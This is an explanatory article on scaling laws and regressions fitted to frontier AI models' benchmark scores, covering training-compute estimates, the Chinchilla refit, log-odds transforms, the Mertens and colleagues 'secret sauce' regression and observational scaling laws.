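# Regressions and scaling laws fitted to the benchmark scores of frontier AI models

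## Benchmark scores, training compute and fitted curves

Regressions and scaling laws for AI models are formulas that researchers fit to the measured performance of existing models, to forecast how later models will perform or to work out what caused past gains. The measurements come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers are mostly interested in frontier models, which are among the most capable when released. Some researchers predict scores from the amount of computation used in training, and others from the release date, the developer, or the same model's scores on other benchmarks.

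### What a score is

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a typical benchmark, a multiple-choice exam of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, including mathematics, law and psychology. The score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The model first receives five worked examples and writes out its reasoning. A program then searches the text for the final answer and picks an option at random if it finds none. Written reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 19%, and rewording the prompt in 24 different styles shifted scores by about 2%. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same set-up.

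Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the scores of leading models crowd together near the top. On MMLU, the older exam that MMLU-Pro is based on, most leading models of early and mid 2024 scored between 86% and 87%. GPT-4o and its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on the harder MMLU-Pro.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, while the training program adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the estimate of training compute that nearly everyone uses. Predicting one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 2N operations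 for a model with N parameters. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes a total compute of C ≈ 6ND.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. With N as the number of parameters and D as the number of training tokens, the 6ND approximation gives 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) = 3.79×10^25 FLOP, close to Meta's own figure of 3.8×10^25. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports full operation counts for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and these were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND value.

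Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token, and only those count towards N. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. That gives about 9.7×10^24 FLOP; using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would make the estimate 33 times too high. The estimate also excludes the compute DeepSeek used after pre-training to train a set of specialist models, partly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), and then to train a single model to imitate them.

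Training compute is harder to estimate for models whose developers publish neither the parameter count N nor the number of training tokens D. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models, describes how to estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed that real runs achieve, typically 30% to 50%. Epoch AI gives its estimates 90% error bands, which range from a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries to a factor of 31 for "speculative" ones, including GPT-4. For some models, it infers compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns that these entries must be excluded from regressions of scores on compute, because the fit would partly reproduce the relationship assumed in making the estimates.

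### Power laws for prediction error

Scaling laws began with prediction error, and benchmark scores came later. The error measure is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss falls as a power of compute,

L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C₀ is a fitted constant and the developer splits the compute well between model size and data. Take logarithms of both sides and the curve becomes a straight line with slope −0.050. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. To halve it takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord makes much of that in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025): the famous straight lines run on logarithmic axes, which hide how steeply returns diminish.

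Small changes in loss can matter a great deal. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, compares a long answer to a production line with 1,000 steps. If each step is 99.9% reliable, 36.8% of the products come out right; at 99.99%, about 90% do. Lambert also argues that nobody can tell from the loss curve alone which behaviours will improve.

The power law is credible in large part because it came from experiments. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of the same kind of text. When they varied the models' depth and width at a fixed parameter count, the loss changed by only a few percent. Because they set the compute themselves and held most other things constant, they could attribute the change in loss to scale. Nobody can run such experiments at the frontier, where a developer can usually afford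 to train its largest model only once. Published frontier models differ in data, methods, developer and date all at once.

Even a controlled experiment can mislead if it holds the wrong thing fixed. From their fits, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and to use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, traced this advice partly to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the size of the adjustments shrinks during training. Kaplan's team had used a single schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. The DeepMind team matched the schedule to the run, trained over 400 models, some of them at nine fixed compute budgets with the model size varied within each, and fitted

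L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that remains even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error added by finite model size and finite data. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best split of a compute budget C, which occurs where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are about equal, as the fits suggest, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that, with both exponents near 0.35, the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A.

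DeepMind then tested the advice on a model far larger than those in the fit. It had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It trained Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same amount of compute, which was almost 200 times the largest of the nine amounts in the experiment. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, including MMLU, where it scored more than seven points higher.

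The published constants in the Chinchilla loss formula were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the formula's errors did not centre on zero, a clear sign of a bad fit. One cause was rounding: β printed as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13%. The other was a fitting program that stopped too early, which also produced error bars so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The refit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. It agrees with the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap of about 0.03 that accompanied a seven-point difference on an exam.

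*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it "remains unclear" why the loss should follow a power law. Developers also deliberately train small models on far more text than the compute-optimal rule advises, because small models cost less to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 tokens per parameter. *UberWeb* (2026) puts its compute at 1.7×10^24 FLOP, about three times Chinchilla's. Two models with equal C can therefore have quite different expected losses, which a regression on C alone ignores.

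### From bounded scores to log-odds

Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line can fit them only over a limited range of training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. They score 48.3%, 66.4% and 73.3% on MMLU-Pro. Between the two smaller models, the score rises by 19 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A line extended at that rate predicts 81% for the 405-billion-parameter model, which is eight points too high, and passes 100% at about 3.5×10^26 FLOP.

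Over a wide range of compute, scores tend to trace an S instead, flat near the floor, steep in the middle and flat again near the ceiling. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found smooth S-curves of this sort across about 100 public models. The standard way to straighten an S is to replace the score p by its log-odds, or logit, ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, higher scores are positive, lower ones negative, and there is no limit in either direction. Equal steps on this scale are unequal steps in percentage points:

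| Log-odds | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

On a log-odds scale, a rise from 95% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 84%. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a regression to 809 models, in which the best score rises from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 units of log-odds. The scale assumes that a score of 100% is possible, but mistakes in the answer key lower the true ceiling. If the ceiling is 93%, a model that reaches it will seem to stall at log-odds of 2.6, however much it improves.

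Blind guessing scores about 11% on MMLU-Pro, where 83% of the questions have ten options and the average is 9.47. If g is the guessing rate and s the raw score, the corrected score is (s − g)/(1 − g), which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect model. The correction lowers the largest Llama's score from 73.3% to 70% and its log-odds only from 1.01 to 0.85. The effect is much larger for low scores. Google's small Gemma-2B drops from 15.9% to 5.5%, and its log-odds from −1.67 to −2.84. A model that does worse than chance gets a negative corrected score, for which log-odds are undefined, so the researcher must either drop the model or assign it a small positive score.

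### Fitting the line and checking it

A regression on the three Llama models fits a line to their corrected log-odds, plotted against the logarithm of compute. A residual is the vertical distance from the line to a model's point, and least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Here that line rises by 0.69 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the residuals, from the smallest model to the largest, are −0.06, +0.12 and −0.07.

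R-squared is 1 minus the sum of squared residuals divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the line fits no better than the average. R-squared is 0.97 for the three Llama models and 0.53 for the 809 models studied by Mertens and colleagues, which are far more varied.

A high R-squared is easy to get with few points, and it does not guarantee a good forecast. A line fitted to only the two smaller Llamas would have passed through both exactly, with an R-squared of 1, but would have forecast 79% for the largest model, nearly six points above the real score. Comparing that forecast with the real score is an out-of-sample test, because the largest model was not used in the fit. The forecast is also an extrapolation, to about six times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model. Interpolation, which stays inside the range of the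 data, is usually safer. A line through the smallest and largest Llamas puts the middle one at about 62%, four points too low.

Meta used its largest model to improve the two smaller ones after pre-training, so the smaller models probably score higher than they would have with their own compute alone. This flattens the fitted line in a way that the R-squared doesn't show.

Researchers try to remove some of these differences with fixed effects, which are separate constants that the regression estimates for each group, such as each developer. With developer fixed effects, the fit is a set of parallel lines, one per developer, and their shared slope depends only on comparisons among models from the same developer. This removes the effect of a steady advantage, such as better data year after year, but not of one that grows with the developer's compute.

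### Four kinds of fit, three views of them

The fits in the literature differ first of all in what stands on each axis.

- Score on compute. The outcome is a benchmark score, usually in log-odds, and the main predictor is the logarithm of training compute.
- Score on other scores. Ruan and colleagues, for example, predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, from its results on simpler benchmarks.
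- Capability index on date. The index condenses many benchmarks into one number per model; the best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian statistical model in November 2026.
- Task length on date. The outcome is a time horizon: how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it half the time.

A model's release date is easy to look up, even when its developer keeps everything else secret. It is only a proxy for the compute, data and methods that accumulate over time, and does not itself cause scores to rise.

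Researchers disagree about how much these fits can show. Some hold that training compute explains most of the gains in capability and that the fitted slope measures its effect. Others judge a fit only by how well it predicts the scores of the next models, whatever the causes. Sceptics say the curves only describe the models that have existed so far, and do not justify causal claims or confident forecasts.

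## The view that training compute explains capability gains

The strongest statistical case for this view comes from Mertens and colleagues at MIT. They used a regression to test whether leading developers owe their position to scale, to methods shared across the field, or to private techniques, the "secret sauce" of their title. They estimate that scale accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that shared and private methods matter far more for small, cheap models.

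### The models in the data

The data cover the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which the company Hugging Face ran the same tests on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The leaderboard had no closed models and lacked several of the largest open ones, so the researchers took scores for these from TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro. Some of the TIGER Lab scores were reported by the models' developers. The researchers calculated training compute as 6ND and collected most token counts by hand from release papers and developers' web pages.

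Many of the 809 models are variants of one another, because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model (train it a little further on chosen examples) and upload the result. On the leaderboard, 770 models derive from 211 base models. The researchers generally gave each variant its base model's token count, so variants of one base model have practically the same compute in the data, and compute cannot explain the differences between their scores.

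Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The data do not include the compute a model uses while answering, so reasoning models would look more efficient than they are. The scores are adjusted for guessing. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* sets the guessing rate at 10%, which is slightly below the true rate, as the Hugging Face user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*. Using the true rate would lower a score of 15% by one point and hardly change a score of 85%.

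### The regression, term by term

The equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε,

where y is a model's score, C is its training compute, δ depends on the period of release, ν depends on the developer and ε is the residual.

The compute coefficient β is 0.789. Ten times the compute increases the log-odds by 0.79, which raises a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 85% to 93%.

The period effect δ represents shared progress in methods. The researchers split the releases into three periods and used the first, October 2022 to September 2023, as the baseline. For the same compute and developer, a model's log-odds are 0.702 above the baseline in the second period and 0.692 above it in the third, which began in July 2024. All the shared progress in the fit therefore falls between the first and second periods.

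The developer effect ν, or "secret sauce", compares ten major developers and two groups of other developers (medium and large) with a baseline group of small developers. Nvidia (1.412) and Microsoft (1.407) have the largest effects, and DeepSeek has the smallest of the ten, at 0.282. OpenAI's effect is 0.805, with a standard error of 0.692, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

This regression is more persuasive than a plain line fitted to scores and compute because it includes period and developer fixed effects. Later models tend to be larger and to use newer methods, and a plain line would attribute the gains from both to compute. Rich developers may likewise have both more chips and better engineers. The fixed effects remove advantages that all models from the same period share or that stay constant for a developer, but the regression is still weaker evidence than an experiment.

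Mertens and colleagues convert period and developer effects into compute factors, which say how much extra compute would have had the same effect on the score. To find the factor M for a period effect δ, set the gain from better methods equal to the gain from multiplying compute by M:

β·log₁₀(C) + δ = β·log₁₀(M·C) = β·log₁₀(C) + β·log₁₀(M).

The terms in C cancel, leaving log₁₀(M) = δ/β, or M = 10^(δ/β). For shared progress up to the third period, δ/β is 0.692/0.789 = 0.877, so M is 10^0.877, or 7.5. This means a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match a late-2024 model. For Microsoft relative to small developers, δ/β is 1.407/0.789 = 1.783, so M is about 60. For DeepSeek, M is 2.3.

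Small errors in β change the factors a lot because β is in the denominator of an exponent. Its standard error is 0.192. The same period effect would translate into a factor of 14 if β were one standard error lower, and a factor of 5 if it were one standard error higher. Microsoft's factor would range from about 230 down to 27. The developers' ranking would stay the same, since every effect is divided by the same β.

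The residuals are also large. Among models from the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times more compute. Mertens and colleagues interpret this as a sign of experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning within companies. However, the residuals also include errors in the compute figures, so a model whose compute is overstated looks less efficient than it is.

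### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

To explain progress at the frontier, the researchers compare the best-scoring model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (10^23.9 FLOP, 30.2%), with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (10^27.6 FLOP, 84.6%). The published coefficients give the following breakdown in log-odds.

| Term | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and compute | −2.24 | +0.68 | +2.92 |
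| Period | 0 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Developer | +0.53 | +0.80 | +0.27 |
| Model residual | +0.87 | −0.47 | −1.34 |
| Log-odds of the score | −0.84 | +1.70 | +2.54 |

Training compute grew by 3.7 powers of ten, or about 5,000-fold, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. At 0.789 log-odds per power of ten, that adds 2.92, which is more than the whole increase in the log-odds. If only compute had changed, the formula would have raised Llama 2 70B's score from 30% to 89%, four points above GPT-4.5's actual score. Shared progress adds another 0.7 to the log-odds and the difference between OpenAI and Meta adds 0.3, while the residual subtracts 1.3. The core of the case for compute is that even a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is small next to a 5,000-fold increase in scale.

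The negative residual is nearly twice as large as the contribution of shared progress. From its size, date and developer, the formula predicts 15% for Llama 2 70B, which scored twice that. It predicts 90% for GPT-4.5, which scored about five points lower. Llama 2 70B led its period partly because it was unusually good for its compute, while GPT-4.5 led because it was enormous, if the compute figure in the data is right.

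A 95% interval for β runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.2, which puts compute's contribution between 1.5 and 4.3. Even 1.5 is more than the estimates for shared progress and developer effects combined.

### Three different shares

Three percentages for the importance of compute appear in the paper or follow from it, and they measure different things.

Compute explains 32% of the variation between models. This share comes from a Shapley decomposition of R-squared, which adds compute, periods and developers to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R-squared. Periods and developers together explain another 21%, and the remaining 47% is residual. The 32% describes differences among all 809 models, very few of which are at the frontier, so it is weak evidence about what happens there. It also depends on which models are in the sample. Among the 122 models from major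 developers it rises to 45%, because much of the unexplained variation comes from small developers. In the full sample, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. A sample with a narrower range would tend to give a lower share even if compute had the same effect on each model.

Compute makes up 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, and the headline range of 80% to 90% is based on these two figures. The paper's abstract describes the range as a share of "performance differences", while MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary by the researchers' own institute, describes it as a share of performance. The second description is closer, because the researchers add up the components of one model's log-odds and divide the compute component by the total.

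Such a share needs a zero, a level of compute at which the compute component counts as nothing, and the regression does not supply one. On a logarithmic scale, one can count the powers of ten from anywhere, as long as the constant changes to match. The published percentages come out if the count starts at about 10^18 FLOP, where the formula predicts a score of 0.1% for a small developer in the first period. Other starting points fit the data equally well and give other shares:

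| Compute counted from | Share for Llama 2 70B | Share for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 95% |
| 10^18 FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 62% | 84% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 34% | 78% |

The zero points of the other components are also arbitrary. Developer effects are positive only because small developers are the baseline. If Microsoft were the baseline, the effects for Meta and OpenAI would both be negative. The share attributed to compute rises from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 in every row, but the level of 80% to 90% is meaningful only relative to the chosen zero.

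Measuring the change between two models avoids this problem, because subtracting one model's log-odds from the other's cancels both the constant and the starting point for counting compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, log-odds rose by 2.54 units. Compute contributed 2.92 units, or 115% of the gain, and the share exceeds 100% because another component is negative. This figure best supports the claim that scale drove progress at the frontier, but it depends heavily on which two models are compared and on their compute.

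Starting from Llama 2 70B makes the growth in compute look larger than it was. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, inside the first period, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about 26 times that of Llama 2 70B. Part of the 5,000-fold increase is therefore the gap between a leading open model and a closed one that already existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, or a factor of 56 over the full two and a half years of the data.

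### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5 or of its training data. For this model and 15 others, Mertens and colleagues took figures from the *Models Table* on LifeArchitect.ai, which lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. They acknowledge that the table's figures are very uncertain, but used them to avoid leaving out important frontier models.

Another problem is that the table lists all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models, including those that are idle for any given token, while the 6ND formula should use only the active ones. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* guesses that the model has 5 to 7 trillion parameters, of which only about 600 billion are active, and that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute as for GPT-4. That would be around 2×10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of the figure in the regression.

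Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the total is between 1.2×10^26 and 5.6×10^26 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also fits the lower estimates better than the regression's figure. A year after GPT-4.5 came out, it stated that the largest training runs had "likely exceeded" 10^26 FLOP, and the regression's figure is 40 times that.

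Epoch AI's list of the largest models has a lower estimate still, 6.4×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI inferred it from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models of known compute, so it serves here only as a lower comparison. With β and the other coefficients held at their published values, the estimates give these results:

| Basis of the estimate | GPT-4.5's compute (FLOP) | Gain from compute | Change in residual |
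|---|---|---|---|
| *Models Table*, all parameters | 4.0×10^27 | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| Epoch AI, chips and training time | 1.2 to 5.6×10^26 | +1.7 to +2.2 | −0.1 to −0.7 |
| Epoch AI, benchmark scores | 6.4×10^25 | +1.5 | +0.1 |

With the hardware estimate, compute accounts for roughly 70% to 90% of the gain in log-odds. It is still by far the largest component, but it can no longer account for the entire gain. The hardware estimate also removes at least half of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency, which suggests that much of the negative residual came from overstated compute.

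Mertens and colleagues also refitted the regression without the 16 models from the *Models Table* and found that scaling was still the dominant source of progress at the frontier among the remaining 793. In this smaller sample, the last model in the comparison is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with a score of 73.2%. The researchers attribute 1.5 units of log-odds to compute, 0.7 to shared progress, −0.3 to the developer and −0.7 to the model. These parts add up to 1.2, but their table gives a total of 2.5, and the two scores are 1.8 apart. With the coefficients of the full sample, the model effect is about −0.1 and the parts add up to 1.8.

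A larger problem is DeepSeek-V3's compute, which the researchers put at 10^25.8 FLOP. DeepSeek (2024) reports 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The 10^25.8 comes from using all 671 billion parameters in the formula. Using only the active ones gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or 10^24.5, which is 18 times less. The higher figure can't be right, because DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training. To perform 10^25.8 operations in that time, each chip would have had to run at about three times its peak speed, even in the fast 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work.

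With the corrected figure, DeepSeek-V3 has only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and compute accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8 units gained. Shared progress accounts for 0.7 and the model's own residual for about 0.9. DeepSeek also trained the model to imitate the reasoning of one of its R1 models. This last stage used 0.2% of the total chip-hours, not counting the training of R1. These numbers are approximate, because a full refit using active parameters for every mixture-of-experts model could change the coefficients. Still, compute is no longer the main source of progress in this comparison, so the result is weaker under the check meant to guard it against doubtful data on closed models.

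### Small models and a second benchmark

Mertens and colleagues themselves give methods the larger role below the frontier. They followed the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. This was Google's Flan-UL2 in early 2023, with 10^23.1 FLOP and a score of 16.6%, and later Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4 FLOP and a score of 18.0%. Compute fell 50-fold, which alone would have lowered the log-odds by 1.4. Progress shared across developers added 0.7, and the difference between Nvidia's developer effect and Google's added 0.8.

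When the researchers included small developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of almost 8,000. This figure is less reliable than the 50-fold reduction because it depends on the most efficient model out of hundreds. One wrong token count, or one model fine-tuned on the test questions, could produce it.

The 50-fold reduction leaves out some of the compute involved. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left, and the compute figure covers only the retraining. Mertens and colleagues count the use of such larger "teacher" models as part of a developer's secret sauce, so some of the effect attributed to secret sauce comes from compute that the developer had already used on another model. In this respect, the regression may understate the importance of compute for small models.

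Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. Compute's share of the top score, subject to the same arbitrary zero, fell from 75% at the start to 73% at the end, whereas on MMLU-Pro it had risen. Shared progress amounted to a factor of 11, compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro. Models at the 90th percentile were 186 times as efficient as those at the 10th, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest that some developers worked on mathematics in particular. If so, how much a regression attributes to methods depends on whether developers were trying to improve on the benchmark it uses.

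### Robustness checks

Most of the other checks concern the form of the equation. The researchers tried two asymmetric S-curves in place of the symmetric one. They also replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth trend over months, in case some developers' release schedules had distorted the effects. Finally, they added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of major developers. None of these changes affected the results much. When the researchers put the ten reasoning models back in, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest component.

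The researchers also tested whether β had changed. The compute factors rest on the assumption that better methods act like extra compute and help models of all sizes equally. If methods instead made each additional unit of compute more productive, β would rise over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. Neither increase is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that there is no meaningful evidence of a shift. But the standard errors on the increases, 0.17 and 0.19, are larger than the increases, so the test could easily have missed a real change of this size. The slope also differs between subsets of the models and is lower among major developers' large models.

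All of these checks except the one without the *Models Table* use the same compute figures. They are good evidence that the shape of the curve and the definition of the periods do not matter much, but they cannot reveal an error in the shared data.

### Access to compute

Mertens and colleagues conclude from their results that any company or country is unlikely to keep a lead in frontier AI without better access to compute than its rivals, and they expect developers without it to fall behind. They think this helps explain the race to build data centres. If compute grows more slowly, progress at the frontier may slow "significantly", since it will have to rely more on better methods. Below the frontier, they expect capabilities to spread as small models improve, which lowers prices for users and makes misuse cheaper. They expect private techniques to make that spread slower than many people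 assume.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, soon after the data end, provided a test of the first conclusion. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and had used the new techniques behind reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. The regression could not have captured this change, because its last frontier model was GPT-4.5 and it included no reasoning models. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier advanced by 14 points a year on the Epoch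 Capabilities Index, while models without reasoning advanced by 6.

Someone who holds that compute explains capability gains can reply that the count should include the compute developers use in experiments to find new techniques, as well as the final training run. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though its new flagship model took less compute to train. If so, access to compute could matter as much as Mertens and colleagues say, but the C in their equation would not measure it.

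## The view that a fit need only predict well

A forecaster does not need to know what a coefficient measures. A regression that credits compute with the effect of better data can still predict the next model's score well, as long as compute and data keep improving together, though it would mislead a developer who bought more chips and left the data alone. Researchers who take this view judge a fit by its errors on models they left out of it. They can use any predictor that lowers those errors, including a model's scores on other benchmarks, so they can often do without doubtful compute figures like the one for GPT-4.5.

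A fit that has predicted well can fail when an old pattern breaks, as happened with compute when OpenAI released GPT-5. A held-out test can reveal this weakness only if the held-out models differ enough from those used in the fit. Confidence in a fit therefore depends largely on how far beyond the original data researchers have tested it.

### One curve for every developer

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, David Owen (2024) fitted a simple S-curve that predicts benchmark scores from training compute. *Sloth*, by Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), compares this with a more flexible formula and notes that Owen's best fits use the same intercept and slope for every developer. When Owen extrapolated to models with ten times more compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks,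 and 18 points for individual tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection.

Averaging probably accounts for much of the difference. If the errors on 23 tasks were independent, averaging would cut an 18-point error to about 4 points. Ruan and colleagues also found that compute alone predicted performance on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole reasonably well, and they too suggest averaging as the reason. Compute predicted performance on single tasks much less accurately.

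### Predicting scores from other scores

Training compute is a poor measure of capability across model families (sets of models that a developer trained in much the same way at different sizes). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took 15 times as much compute to train as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-1.8B. But BLOOM scored 31% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the Qwen model scored 47%. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with a measure of capability calculated from ordinary benchmark scores. They call the resulting formulas observational scaling laws because they fitted them to existing models instead of training new ones.

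"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" uses the scores of 77 base models (models without any fine-tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and language. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation and is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. Together these three account for about 97% of the variation, so three numbers can stand in for a model's eight scores.

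Next, they related these components to compute within each family:

S = θ_f·log(C) + ν_f,

where S is the list of a model's three components, C is its training compute, and θ_f and ν_f are constants for family f. For the first component, the R-squared was above 0.9 in each family they examined, which is weak evidence for the many families with only three to five models.

The last equation links the components to the task that the researchers want to predict:

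ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α,

where p is the score on that task. The coefficients β and α have no subscript f, so all families share one S-curve. The central hypothesis is that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but that two models with the same capabilities will do equally well on a new task, whoever made them. If the equation for S is substituted into the one for p, the result is an ordinary compute curve for a single family, with its own slope and intercept.

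Compute plays no part in the prediction, which is why the method works for closed models like GPT-4. Ruan and colleagues use it only to make the units easier to read, by estimating how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match a given model. On MMLU alone, for example, Microsoft's Phi-1.5 matches Llama 2 7B, which was trained with 8.4×10^22 FLOP, using 72 times less compute. Ruan and colleagues suspect that Phi looks so efficient because its compute figure leaves out the compute other models used to generate its training text. This omission does not affect a prediction made from scores.

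#### The held-out tests

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. They chose four tasks, which were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Earlier researchers had called these tasks emergent because models seemed to jump from near-random answers to good ones at some scale. With dozens of models instead of a handful, the jump was a steep but smooth S-curve.

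At first, many of the small models had nearly perfect scores on the arithmetic tasks, so the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed a mathematics benchmark from the predictors. On all four tasks, the capability components predicted the larger models more accurately than compute did. The forecast was less accurate for transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill.

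The much-cited result for agents rests on less evidence. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on another, AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, even though the held-out models scored more than ten points above the fitted ones. But with only one or two test models per benchmark, that accuracy could have been due in large part to luck.

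A better safeguard was to publish the fitted formulas in May 2024 and test them on models released later. By September there were 20 such models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted performance on the emergent tasks well. Their forecasts for grade-school mathematics without written reasoning were somewhat inaccurate, but still better than forecasts based on compute.

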